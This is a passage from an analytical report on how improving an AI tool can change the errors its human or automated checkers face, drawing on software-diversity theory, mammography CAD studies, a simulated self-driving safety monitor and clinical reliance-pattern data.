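| 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.104 | −0.002 | 0.172 |
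| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.140 | −0.004 | 0.174 |

The machine in the last row misses a third more cancers than the original in the first row, yet the system as a whole misses fewer. Strigini and colleagues hoped their approach would help designers identify such situations. But rearranging the machine's failures cannot bring the system's miss rate below 0.166.

To use this in practice, a designer has to find the classes with a high t. Each class must be uniform in difficulty, because a mixture of easier and harder cases can show a high t even if readers ignore the machine.

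### Where the idea of varying difficulty comes from

The idea came from attempts to make software more reliable by writing several versions of it. An engineer can protect against a worn-out part by installing a spare, but a copy of a program contains the same bugs as the original. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers therefore tried having separate teams write programs to the same specification. They hoped the programs would fail independently, so that two programs that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

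*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the best-known experiment on whether different versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems in which three versions voted on the answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some of these trios did worse than some of the single programs.

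One might suspect that the teams had copied each other or made the same mistakes because of similar training. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that no such link is necessary. They considered the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input x. Later writers call this the difficulty of x and write it θ(x). If two teams work separately, the probability that both their programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs that the programs might receive gives

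P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Two programs can therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, just because the same inputs are hard for both.

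Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but both depend on the condition, so the chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not 0.25.

The excess is small here because the two conditions are so similar. It can be much larger when nearly all inputs are trivial and a few are hard. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles 99% of the inputs correctly, but some of the rest cause more than half of the programs that teams might write to fail. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together with probability 0.000034, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as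 high. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together even less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming this in a real project. They cite one experiment that found a negative correlation, but call the case "rather a contrived one".

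Even in safety-critical work, people are tempted to multiply failure rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, recount discussions with engineers involved in licensing a protection system with two channels, either of which could act alone. The system had to fail no more than once in a million demands. The claimed failure probabilities were one in ten thousand for one channel and one in a hundred for the other, which multiply to exactly the required figure. The engineers knew the channels might not be independent, but believed both claims were pessimistic enough to make up for it. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that pessimism about each channel is very different from optimism about their joint failures, and that someone has to show that the pessimism outweighs the optimism.

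A radiologist and a pattern-matching program differ more in how they work than two teams of programmers do, so there is more reason to hope that they find different cases hard. Yet on the questions that Shi and colleagues collected, people and the AI model were wrong together much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Miller's covariance relates the failure probabilities of two components that do not interact, whereas the covariance of m and t in the reader-machine equation relates the machine's failure probability to the difference that its success or failure makes to the reader's result.

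### A better machine leaves different failures behind

When the machine improves unevenly, the mix of cancers it misses changes. Of every 1,000 cancers, the original machine left 63 easy and 41 difficult ones unmarked. After the tenfold improvement on easy cases, it leaves about 6 easy and 41 difficult ones. Readers in the field then find only 20% of the unmarked cancers, down from 54%, even though they perform exactly as before on both classes. Someone auditing the clinic might mistake this drop for complacency and conclude that the readers had stopped searching for unmarked cancers.

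An analyst who had measured r and q over all the cancers together and assumed both would stay the same would have predicted a failure rate of 0.172 with the new machine, but the actual rate is 0.187.

The system at least improves in this example, because the machine gets better on one class and no worse on the other. A real upgrade may do worse on some cases. Suppose that designers retrain the machine and it now misses only 1% of easy cancers but 60% of difficult ones. Its overall miss rate in the field falls by a third, from 10.4% to 6.9%. The system's failure rate rises from 0.189 to

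0.9 × (0.14 + 0.01 × 0.04) + 0.1 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.196

Readers still react in the same way to marked and unmarked cancers within each class. The lower bound is still 0.166, which the system would reach if the machine were perfect on both classes. But as the machine misses fewer cancers overall, the system may not move steadily towards that bound.

Upgrades to real screening software can also be uneven. The newer version of Transpara was clearly better than the older one on only one of the two groups of cancers.

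*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses the same problem in systems where one program does a job and another, the checker, looks for errors in its output. The checker's "coverage" is the probability that it detects a failure when one occurs. Coverage depends on the kinds of failure that the program produces, and if those change, it could in principle take any value from 0 to 1. Engineers nevertheless often treat coverage as a fixed property of the checker, which they can measure once and then multiply by the failure rate of whatever program it checks.

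A more reliable program therefore does not guarantee a more reliable system. A programmer might fix a bug whose effects the checker always caught and, in doing so, introduce a rarer one that the checker cannot detect. Popov and Strigini conclude that an improvement is certain in advance to help only if it corrects some failures without causing new ones.

Testing can have a similar side effect. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, study pairs of programs that improve as testers find and remove their faults. Each program becomes more reliable, but the pair may become less diverse, so the two programs share a larger proportion of their remaining failures. They consider this especially likely with back-to-back testing, in which testers run both programs on the same inputs and look for disagreements. This method misses faults that make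 both programs give the same wrong answer.

### A safer driver in a less safe car

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a simulated self-driving car. A neural network, the "controller", drove the car. A separate safety monitor used laser measurements to track obstacles and braked if a collision seemed imminent. The monitor was a conventional program that did not learn. Only the controller changed, and Terrosi and colleagues saved it at five stages of its training, C1 to C5.

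The researchers tested every stage in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points in a simulated city with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. To see whether the monitor would have prevented a crash, the researchers replayed the recorded drive with the monitor switched on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Under this procedure, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them.

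C2 and C5 were the safest versions of the controller when it drove alone. The table shows how the results changed from C2 to C5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Share of crashes the monitor prevents | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0: 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| h1: twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
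| h2: twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| h3: twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the controller became safer but the complete car became less safe. The largest increase in crashes was at level h2, where the controller alone crashed 26% less often but the car with its monitor crashed 18% more often. C2 had tended to make mistakes that the monitor could handle. Further training removed many of these, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor could not handle.

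An engineer who had measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed it would stay the same with C5 would have predicted about 30% fewer crashes per kilometre, a fall from 0.154 to 0.107 when averaged over the four levels of traffic. In the simulation, the crash rate instead rose by 13%, to 0.174.

The monitor did make every version of the car safer. Training also helped over the longer run, since the car with the monitor crashed less with C5 than with C1 at all four levels. Terrosi and colleagues emphasise how immature their car was. Even C5, driving without the monitor, crashed every two to three and a half kilometres. This gave them plenty of crashes to count, but it makes their figures a poor guide to cars on real roads. They say the result proves that the effect can occur but doesn't indicate how common it is.

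In the reader-machine equation, the controller corresponds to the machine and the monitor to the reader, who can correct the machine's mistakes. The probability that the monitor fails to prevent a crash corresponds to q, and it rose from 0.25 to 0.40 at level h2. The equivalent of r is zero because the experiment did not allow the monitor to turn a safe drive into a crash. The simulated car's crash probability therefore has no floor above zero, and with a perfect controller the car would never crash. A real monitor might brake when there was no danger and cause a rear-end collision, but Terrosi and colleagues left such accidents for later research.

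The monitor is a fixed program that cannot become bored, complacent or overconfident, so its loss of coverage came entirely from the change in the hazards it had to deal with. Human readers could therefore appear to get worse at catching a machine's failures even if their skill and attention stayed the same. The simulation is not direct evidence about how people behave, however. It does not measure how large this effect would be for readers, or whether they would also change their behaviour, for better or worse, as the machine improved.

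The effect may be smaller in mammography than in the simulated car. Every crash of the car begins with a mistake by the controller, so crashes become more frequent in proportion to the share of those mistakes that the monitor misses. But in the two-class example, the machine had correctly marked about three quarters of the missed cancers, and a rise in q would not affect those.

Researchers have recently described the same problem in robot learning, where AI models that interpret images increasingly judge whether a robot has succeeded at a task. As the robot improves, the failures that the judge has to recognise change, which *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) calls "coverage shift". If training removes many failures in which the robot hovers high but leaves those in which it hovers low, an unchanged judge faces fewer failures, but a larger share of them are hard to detect.

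## Can the lower bound be estimated from data?

To calculate the lower bound, an analyst has to know how often readers would miss a cancer if the machine marked every one. No existing machine does that, so the analyst can measure only how often readers miss the cancers that current machines mark, which tend to be easier to detect. A better machine would also mark cancers that current machines overlook, and readers may dismiss a larger share of those marks.

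The symbol r can therefore stand for either the share of marked cancers that readers have missed so far or the share they would miss if the machine marked the rest as well. The slope t is ambiguous in the same way. It can describe an association, meaning that readers and machine tend to fail on the same cases, or an effect, meaning that the machine's output changes what readers decide. A designer needs to know the effect to predict how much a better machine would help, because the association alone is not enough.

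### A slope without any influence

Suppose a reader never looks at the machine's output. The reader misses 10% of easy cancers and 50% of difficult ones, and the machine has the same miss rates. Within each group, their misses are independent.

| | Easy | Difficult | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Marked by the machine | 720 | 100 | 820 |
| Marked, but missed by the reader | 72 | 50 | 122 |
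| Not marked by the machine | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Not marked, and missed by the reader | 8 | 50 | 58 |

Because this reader ignores the marks, a perfect machine would leave the system's failure rate at 0.18. An analyst who saw only the last column would calculate r = 122/820 = 0.149 and q = 58/180 = 0.322, which gives a slope of 0.17. The straight-line model would then wrongly predict that a perfect machine lowers the failure rate to 0.149.

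This is why Strigini and colleagues preferred the name "coherence index" for t. They thought only a more detailed analysis could show how much of a high t is due to the marks, and that such an analysis might need larger trials or be infeasible.

### The error from pooling cases

Readers who do respond to the marks cause a similar problem. In the two-class example with field proportions, the machine marks 837 easy and 59 difficult cancers out of every 1,000. Readers miss 117.2 and 23.6 of these, or 140.8 out of 896. An analyst who pools the classes therefore gets r = 0.157, but a perfect machine would leave a failure rate of 0.166. (This is a calculation from Strigini and colleagues' invented figures, not a measurement.)

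The pooled figure is too low because difficult cancers make up 10% of all the cancers but only 6.6% of the marked ones. In general, the pooled r is the number of marked cancers that readers miss, divided by the number of marked cancers:

pooled r = E[r × (1 − m)] / E[1 − m] = E[r] − cov(m, r) / (1 − E[m])

E[r] is the true lower bound. If the machine tends to miss the cancers that readers would dismiss even with a mark, the covariance is positive and the pooled r underestimates this bound. In the example, the covariance is 0.008, and dividing it by 0.896 gives the gap of 0.009 between the pooled r and E[r].

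The pooled slope is much less accurate. Readers miss 48.2 of the 104 unmarked cancers, so the pooled q is 0.464 and the pooled t is 0.307, whereas t averages 0.086 over the cases. The pooled figures imply that a perfect machine would prevent 32 missed cancers per thousand, but it would actually prevent 23.

Sorting the cases by breast density would not fully remove this error, because the dense-tissue group would still contain both faint and obvious tumours.

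### The same cancers with and without the tool

One check is to have people read the same films without the machine's output. If the slope remains, the output cannot be the cause. The experiment with 50 readers allows this comparison because every reader examined all 60 cancers twice, once with the tool's prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. Alberdi and colleagues sorted both sets of readings by whether the tool had marked the cancer. The table gives the share of cancers that readers missed.

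| | Cancers the tool marked | Cancers it did not mark | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers saw the prompts | 0.124 | 0.594 | 0.47 |
| Readers did not see the prompts | 0.140 | 0.571 | 0.43 |

More than nine tenths of the slope appears when readers see no prompts, so most of it reflects cancers that are hard for both the tool and people.

When readers saw the prompts, they missed marked cancers 1.6 percentage points less often and unmarked cancers 2.3 points more often, but either difference could be chance. Alberdi and colleagues found clearer signs of influence in the 422 cases where a reader reached different decisions about the same cancer with and without prompts. On marked cancers, the decision made with prompts was better 147 times and worse 113 times. On unmarked cancers, it was better 73 times and worse 89 times. By their test, a difference this large between marked and unmarked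 cancers would arise by chance about 3% of the time. However, the test treats the 422 changes as independent, and they came from only 50 readers and 60 cancers, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than that.

The same data show how wrong a forecast can be if it assumes r is zero. Without prompts, readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings, and the tool had marked the cancer in 314 of those. If prompts had led readers to recall every marked cancer and still catch all the cancers they caught without prompts, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. With prompts, it was 24.2%. Alberdi and colleagues mention an earlier study that used a similar approach and estimated the potential gain from prompting at about 16 percentage points.

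What would a perfect tool have left? The experiment cannot say, because nobody saw the 15 unmarked cancers with correct marks. It is possible to calculate a range:

- If correct marks on those 15 cancers made no difference, readers would still miss 59.4% of them, and the floor would be 0.75 × 0.124 + 0.25 × 0.594 = 0.24.
- If correct marks led readers to recall all 15, the floor would be 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.09.
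- If correct marks reduced misses by the same proportion as on the other 45 cancers, about a ninth, the floor would be 0.22.

The measured r of 0.124 is near the optimistic end. It would be the correct lower bound only if readers handled a marked hard cancer as well as they handle an easy one.

### Two studies of the tool's mistakes

The experiment contained too few of the tool's misses to measure q well. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The tool had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing at all on 9.

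In Study 1, twenty readers from the earlier experiment examined the new set with the tool's output. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the earlier experiment. The tool's failures might have misled them, or the new cancers might have been harder to detect. To find out, the researchers ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers examined the same films without the output.

| Tool's output on the cancer | Number of cancers | Recalled in Study 1 (output shown) | Recalled in Study 2 (no output) |
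|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Both explanations are partly right. The slope calculations combine the last two rows because the tool failed on all 20 of those cancers. In Study 1, readers missed 19% of the cancers the tool got right and 61% of those it got wrong, so the apparent slope is 0.42. In Study 2, where readers never saw the tool's output, they missed 10% and 43%, so the slope is 0.33, nearly four fifths of the slope in Study 1.

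The remaining difference suggests that the output did some harm, mainly on the cancers without any marks. Six readers in Study 2 recalled a cancer that nobody had recalled in Study 1, and four recalled another. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took a lack of prompts as reassurance. They may have searched unmarked films less carefully, or dismissed something ambiguous because the tool had not marked it.

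The size of the harm is hard to judge because the researchers did not assign readers to the two studies at random. They planned Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. They considered the two groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 in Study 2. The readers in Study 1 also recalled fewer healthy patients (10% against 14%) and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, but neither difference was statistically significant. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the whole nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, and lowered recall of the other cancers equally, the tool's output would account for a drop of 4 points on the wrongly marked cancers and 16 on the unmarked ones.

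The tool also did much worse on the new set than it normally did, failing on two thirds of the cancers, against about 30% in the earlier experiment. The researchers did not warn the readers, and they kept the number of correct marks and the rate of false prompts close to what the readers were used to. Ten of the 20 readers later completed a questionnaire. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful. Study 1 may therefore have measured how people respond to a tool they trust more than they should.

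Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers from Study 2 went through the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. From their comments, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram, and the tool had failed on all six. Without these six, readers recalled 61% of the cancers in Study 1 and 73% in Study 2, still a statistically significant difference, and the slopes fall to 0.34 and 0.28. Removing six films thus reduces the slope in Study 1 by a fifth, although the readers' behaviour is the same.

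### How a null average can hide opposite effects

In the experiment with 50 readers, the prompts had no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether this average concealed different effects on different readers and cancers.

They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They calculated each reader's "discriminating ability", also without prompts, as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled. Someone who recalled patients at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They then used a regression to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with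 and without prompts.

The estimates suggested that prompts helped in some combinations and did harm in others. Povyakalo and colleagues used this pattern to divide the readers and cancers into groups, and then compared the actual decisions:

- The 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers when they had prompts (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8).
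- The 6 most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

These changes produce an average close to zero. The 44 readers made 1,980 readings of the 45 cancers, with about 32 extra recalls. The 6 readers made 90 readings of the 15 cancers, with about 13 fewer recalls. The other 930 or so readings hardly changed on balance. Overall, misses fell from 741 to 724 in about 3,000 readings, a drop of roughly half a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

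Povyakalo and colleagues attribute the null result to positive and negative effects that cancelled out, but this is only part of the explanation. Even without the negative effects, 32 extra recalls would have raised the overall recall rate by only one percentage point. They are right, however, that the average depends on who took part and which films they read. The same tool might do harm in a clinic with more highly discriminating readers or more difficult cancers.

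The evidence for harm to the best readers is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues call their method exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects seemed largest, which tends to exaggerate differences. Regression to the mean could also contribute, since people selected for doing well on one occasion usually do less well on the next. Without prompts, the six readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the other 44 recalled 29%. A fall of 14.5 points would take the six to about 26%, close to the rest. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression to the mean mattered much, because readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they recalled. But with only 50 readers and a p-value of 0.08, this is weak evidence against regression to the mean.

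These figures also do not measure r and q, because the cancers were grouped by how hard they were for people to detect, not by whether the tool marked them. The tool had marked about four fifths of the easier cancers and a quarter of the harder ones. When the researchers repeated the comparison separately for correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers, they found no significant effect in either group.

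### Showing the same case with right and wrong output

An ordinary randomised trial decides by chance who gets the machine. This measures the machine's effect but doesn't identify r and q, because the marks still fall mostly on the easier cancers. To separate the effect of a mark from the difficulty of the case, researchers would have to randomise the machine's output. For each cancer, a random half of the readers would see a correct mark and the other half would not. The miss rates in the two halves would estimate r(x) and q(x) for that cancer. Averaging r(x) over a representative set of cancers would give the lower bound.

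Researchers can do this with old films, where they know the location of every cancer and can place the marks themselves. Poller, Zheng and colleagues took a step in this direction with 120 mammograms. They showed each film without cues and in four cued versions, in which the cues marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or 2 false cues per image. This let them set the machine's error rates instead of accepting those of a real machine.

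A simulated machine does not solve the problem if its errors still fall on the hard cases. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 participants made decisions about medical emergencies, some of them with recommendations from a simulated AI. Each participant received nine correct and three incorrect recommendations. To make the mistakes realistic, the researchers placed them on treatments that a statistical model had rated as borderline. People might well have done worse on those decisions than on others even without a recommendation. Realistic errors are useful for studying how people cope with a particular machine, but they bring back the association between machine errors and hard cases that randomisation is meant to remove.

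Statistical adjustment is a possible substitute. An analyst could compare cases to which the AI assigns the same probability of disease, assuming they are equally hard for people. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) criticises a recent method that relies on a similar assumption, that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability implied by the AI's output. The assumption typically fails when the person and the AI tend to err on the same cases for reasons that the AI's output does not capture. For example, two cancers can get the same score from the AI even though a radiologist can see only one of them.

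Researchers could estimate the lower bound alone without showing readers any wrong output, by marking every cancer correctly and counting how many the readers still miss. But readers who discover that the tool never overlooks a cancer may start to trust it more. To keep readers' reactions as they are, the researchers would have to leave randomly chosen cancers unmarked about as often as the present machine does. To learn how readers would behave once used to a perfect machine, they would have to mark every cancer for long enough that readers' habits could change. The two experiments might give different lower bounds.

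### Enough failures, but not too many

Measuring q requires many cancers that the machine has failed to mark. In the experiment with 50 readers, q came from 749 readings but only 15 cancers, so exchanging one cancer for another could change it by up to 7 percentage points. Fixing this would require more unmarked cancers rather than more readers, but adding them might also change how people use the machine.

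*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways in which the design of an experiment can change how much people follow an algorithm. In the models, people follow it more if they see its advice on a larger share of cases, and less if it flags more cases as high risk than they can deal with or if they see it make more mistakes. These are assumptions based on earlier psychological research. Raji and Liu simulate their consequences using data from an experiment in which a judge in Wisconsin saw risk scores for some defendants.

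If the models are right, readers would learn to distrust the machine from a test set full of its failures. They might then dismiss more correct marks, which raises r, and search unmarked films more carefully, which lowers q. But this can happen only if readers find out about the mistakes. In a short session without feedback they may not, and the questionnaires from Study 1 suggest that some did not.

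The unrealistically high share of cancers in test sets raises a similar difficulty. Hiding test cases in routine work could solve it. Alberdi and colleagues proposed adding occasional fictitious cases with incorrect output to the normal workload, to remind readers of the kinds of mistakes the tool makes. The same procedure could measure r and q if researchers randomly varied whether each planted cancer had a correct mark. Suppose 50 readers each examine 300 mammograms a week, and one in 200 is a planted cancer. In a year they would read planted cancers about 3,900 times, compared with 3,000 in the original experiment, and cancer would still be rare. The clinic would need a reliable way to keep planted cases out of patients' records.

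Readers' reactions can also change as they gain experience with the machine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They divide the total effect of assistance at a given point into the "immediate effect" of receiving it for the first time and the "habituation effect", the further change from having received it on every earlier case. A tool might help at first and do harm later, once people have stopped checking its output, and a single average over the trial could hide both the help and the harm.

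To measure the two effects separately, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. On any given day, some people would be new to the tool while others had used it for months. Researchers could test those who had just lost it to see whether using it had changed how well they work unaided. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, so it does not show how people adapt to an upgrade. The lower bound depends on the r that remains after habituation, which a short experiment may not reveal.

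### Learning from trials of real machines

In a working clinic, nobody could ethically remove correct marks at random from patients' films, but a trial could randomly assign which of two versions of the machine the reader sees. Some cancers would be marked by only one version, and researchers could use those to compare the effects of right and wrong output on the same kind of case.

*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) recommends including several models in a trial, partly so that researchers can test their assumptions. For example, if readers' reactions do not depend on how good the machine is, readers should do equally well with two versions of it on the cancers that both versions mark. A difference there would show that r had changed.

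The drawback is that this requires many patients. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women and the versions disagree on a tenth of them, a trial would need 200,000 women to collect 100 such cancers. The results would also apply only to cancers on which the versions disagree, not to those that both miss.

Researchers can still calculate limits on a new machine's effect when it was not in the trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) does this with two main assumptions. The first is that a correct output never leads to a worse result than an incorrect one. The second is that people trust a model more if it performs better on the type of case in front of them, so its correct outputs help at least as much as before and its incorrect ones do at least as much harm. In this report's notation, r cannot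 rise and q cannot fall as the machine improves.

Under these assumptions, the 50 readers using a perfect tool would miss at most 24% of the cancers, the top of the range calculated above. They could miss less than 9%, because trusting the tool more might also lead them to miss fewer of the cancers it already marks.

Both assumptions could be wrong. Readers who distrust a tool might react against its correct marks. In Study 1, readers who saw cancers correctly marked recalled fewer of them than readers who saw no marks, although that difference may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues provide tests that use trials with more than one model. The first assumption is false if, on the same kind of case, people do worse on average with the model that is right than with the one that is wrong. Passing this test does not prove the assumption true, since an average can hide harm to individuals and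 a future model may behave differently.

They tried the method in simulations based on the Wisconsin court data, with results scored from 0 to 1. One retrained model raised alerts on 46% of defendants, compared with 28% for the model in the simulated trial. For this retrained model, the limits were 0.62 and 0.74, and the true value was 0.73. Chen and Oberst's earlier method, which does not use the correctness of individual predictions, gave a range three times as wide. The new method's limits widen as a model's output differs more from what people saw in the trial. For a model that raised alerts on 80% of defendants, they were 0.43 and 0.76.

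## How often do people fail when an AI is right?

Few studies of AI assistance report r. Most report only how often people were wrong with the AI's help, which is the system's failure probability P, and how often the AI was wrong by itself, which is m. Together, P and m limit what r can be, even if nobody recorded which wrong decisions followed a correct output.

### Limits on r from two totals

The starting point is again

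P = r × (1 − m) + q × m

Since q is at most 1, the cases that the machine gets wrong contribute at most m to P. The remaining failures, at least P − m, must have followed a correct output. Correct outputs make up a share 1 − m of the cases, so

r ≥ (P − m) / (1 − m)

Similarly, q cannot be below zero, so the upper limit is P / (1 − m). The lower limit is above zero only when people using the AI make more mistakes than the AI does alone.

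A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant in a lawsuit does not respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that checks whether debt collectors' requests for such judgments meet seven legal requirements. For each requirement, a language model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites supporting passages from the case files. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant.

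One requirement is that the creditor must not request more than the original complaint asked for. The published accuracy figures imply that the assistant gave 14 wrong recommendations in 204 reviews, and that the students who saw its recommendations made 19 wrong decisions. P is therefore 0.093 and m is 0.069, which gives

r ≥ (0.093 − 0.069) / (1 − 0.069) = 0.026

The students made 19 wrong decisions. Even if they copied all 14 of the assistant's mistakes, the other 5 wrong decisions must have followed correct recommendations. At most, all 19 followed correct recommendations, of which there were 190, so r is no higher than 19/190, or 0.10. In 18 of the 19 errors, the students were too strict and rejected a request that met the requirement.

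The lower limit can be far below the true value. In the knee study from Campagner and colleagues' collection, the clinicians' final diagnoses were wrong 22.7% of the time and the AI's 19.8%, so the inequality gives r ≥ 0.04, while the full counts give r = 0.20. The limit is lower because it is the value r would have if the clinicians had repeated all of the AI's mistakes, but they avoided two thirds of them.

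A worse problem arises if people did not see the output that m describes, which can easily happen with chatbots. Researchers often test a model on complete descriptions of cases, but someone chatting with it may leave out an important fact. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of complete descriptions wrong, and people who consult it about the same cases reach the wrong answer 50% of the time. The inequality gives r ≥ 0.44, as if people had rejected a lot of good advice. But if users left out so much that the chatbot was wrong in 45% of the actual conversations, r could be as low as 0.09. The difference matters because a better chatbot could ask for the missing facts. Researchers would have to read the conversations to find out how often the chatbot was right.

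A study of chest images by Jiyoung Song and colleagues shows how far a model's accuracy can depend on the set-up. As AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports, GPT-5 diagnosed 76% of the cases correctly from descriptions that radiologists had written, while the older GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, managed only 27%. (The models differed as well as the inputs, so the descriptions may not explain the whole gap.)

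Ten readers then saw the models' suggestions and the reasons given for them. When the reasons were of higher quality, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). These ratios would lower an r of 0.20 to 0.16 and raise a q of 0.50 to 0.63. A model that gives better reasons can therefore lower the floor while making its remaining mistakes more harmful.

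### Eight reliance patterns

If researchers record people's answers before and after they see the AI's, they can calculate r exactly and see how the failures happen. Campagner and colleagues did this for their seven clinical studies, noting whether the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right (1) or wrong (0). This gives eight "reliance patterns". The last column of the table adds up the decisions in all seven studies.

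| Pattern | First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Campagner and colleagues' name | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 2,385 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 316 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 1,944 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 1,716 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 855 |
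| 101 | right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 2,512 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 278 |
| 111 | right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 17,215 |

The failures behind r are the ones where the AI was right and the final answer was wrong, patterns 010 and 110. Those behind q are 000 and 100. Writing N for the number of decisions with a given pattern,

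r = (N010 + N110) / (N010 + N011 + N110 + N111)

q = (N000 + N100) / (N000 + N001 + N100 + N101)

Clinicians who agreed with a correct AI from the start changed to a wrong answer in only 278 of 17,493 decisions (1.6%). But clinicians who started with a wrong answer still gave a wrong answer 53% of the time after the AI showed them the right one. So in these studies, r depends mainly on how often clinicians are wrong at first and how willing they are to change their minds.

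That willingness varied a great deal between the studies:

| Study | Clinicians | Accuracy: first answer, AI, final | Stayed wrong although the AI was right | Switched from right to wrong when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 76%, 80%, 77% | 84% | 9% |
| ECG | 21 | 59%, 70%, 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 | 79%, 78%, 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Bleeding risk | 274 in all three | 73%, 83%, 78% | 63% | 15% |
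| Capsule endoscopy | (same group) | 78%, 81%, 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | (same group) | 83%, 80%, 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 21 | 77%, 73%, 80% | 23% | 36% |

The colorectal study had the lowest r of the seven, 0.05, but its endoscopists were the most easily misled. The orthopaedists in the spinal study were hard to mislead and readily accepted correct advice, although they reviewed only 12 X-rays. For the first three studies, the published counts include more decisions than the stated numbers of clinicians and cases would produce (840 instead of 420 for the ECGs), so their percentages are less certain.

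All the clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This may have made them more attached to their own, so r could be lower when the AI's answer is visible from the start. But people who see the AI's answer first may find it harder to notice its mistakes.

### The dominance trap

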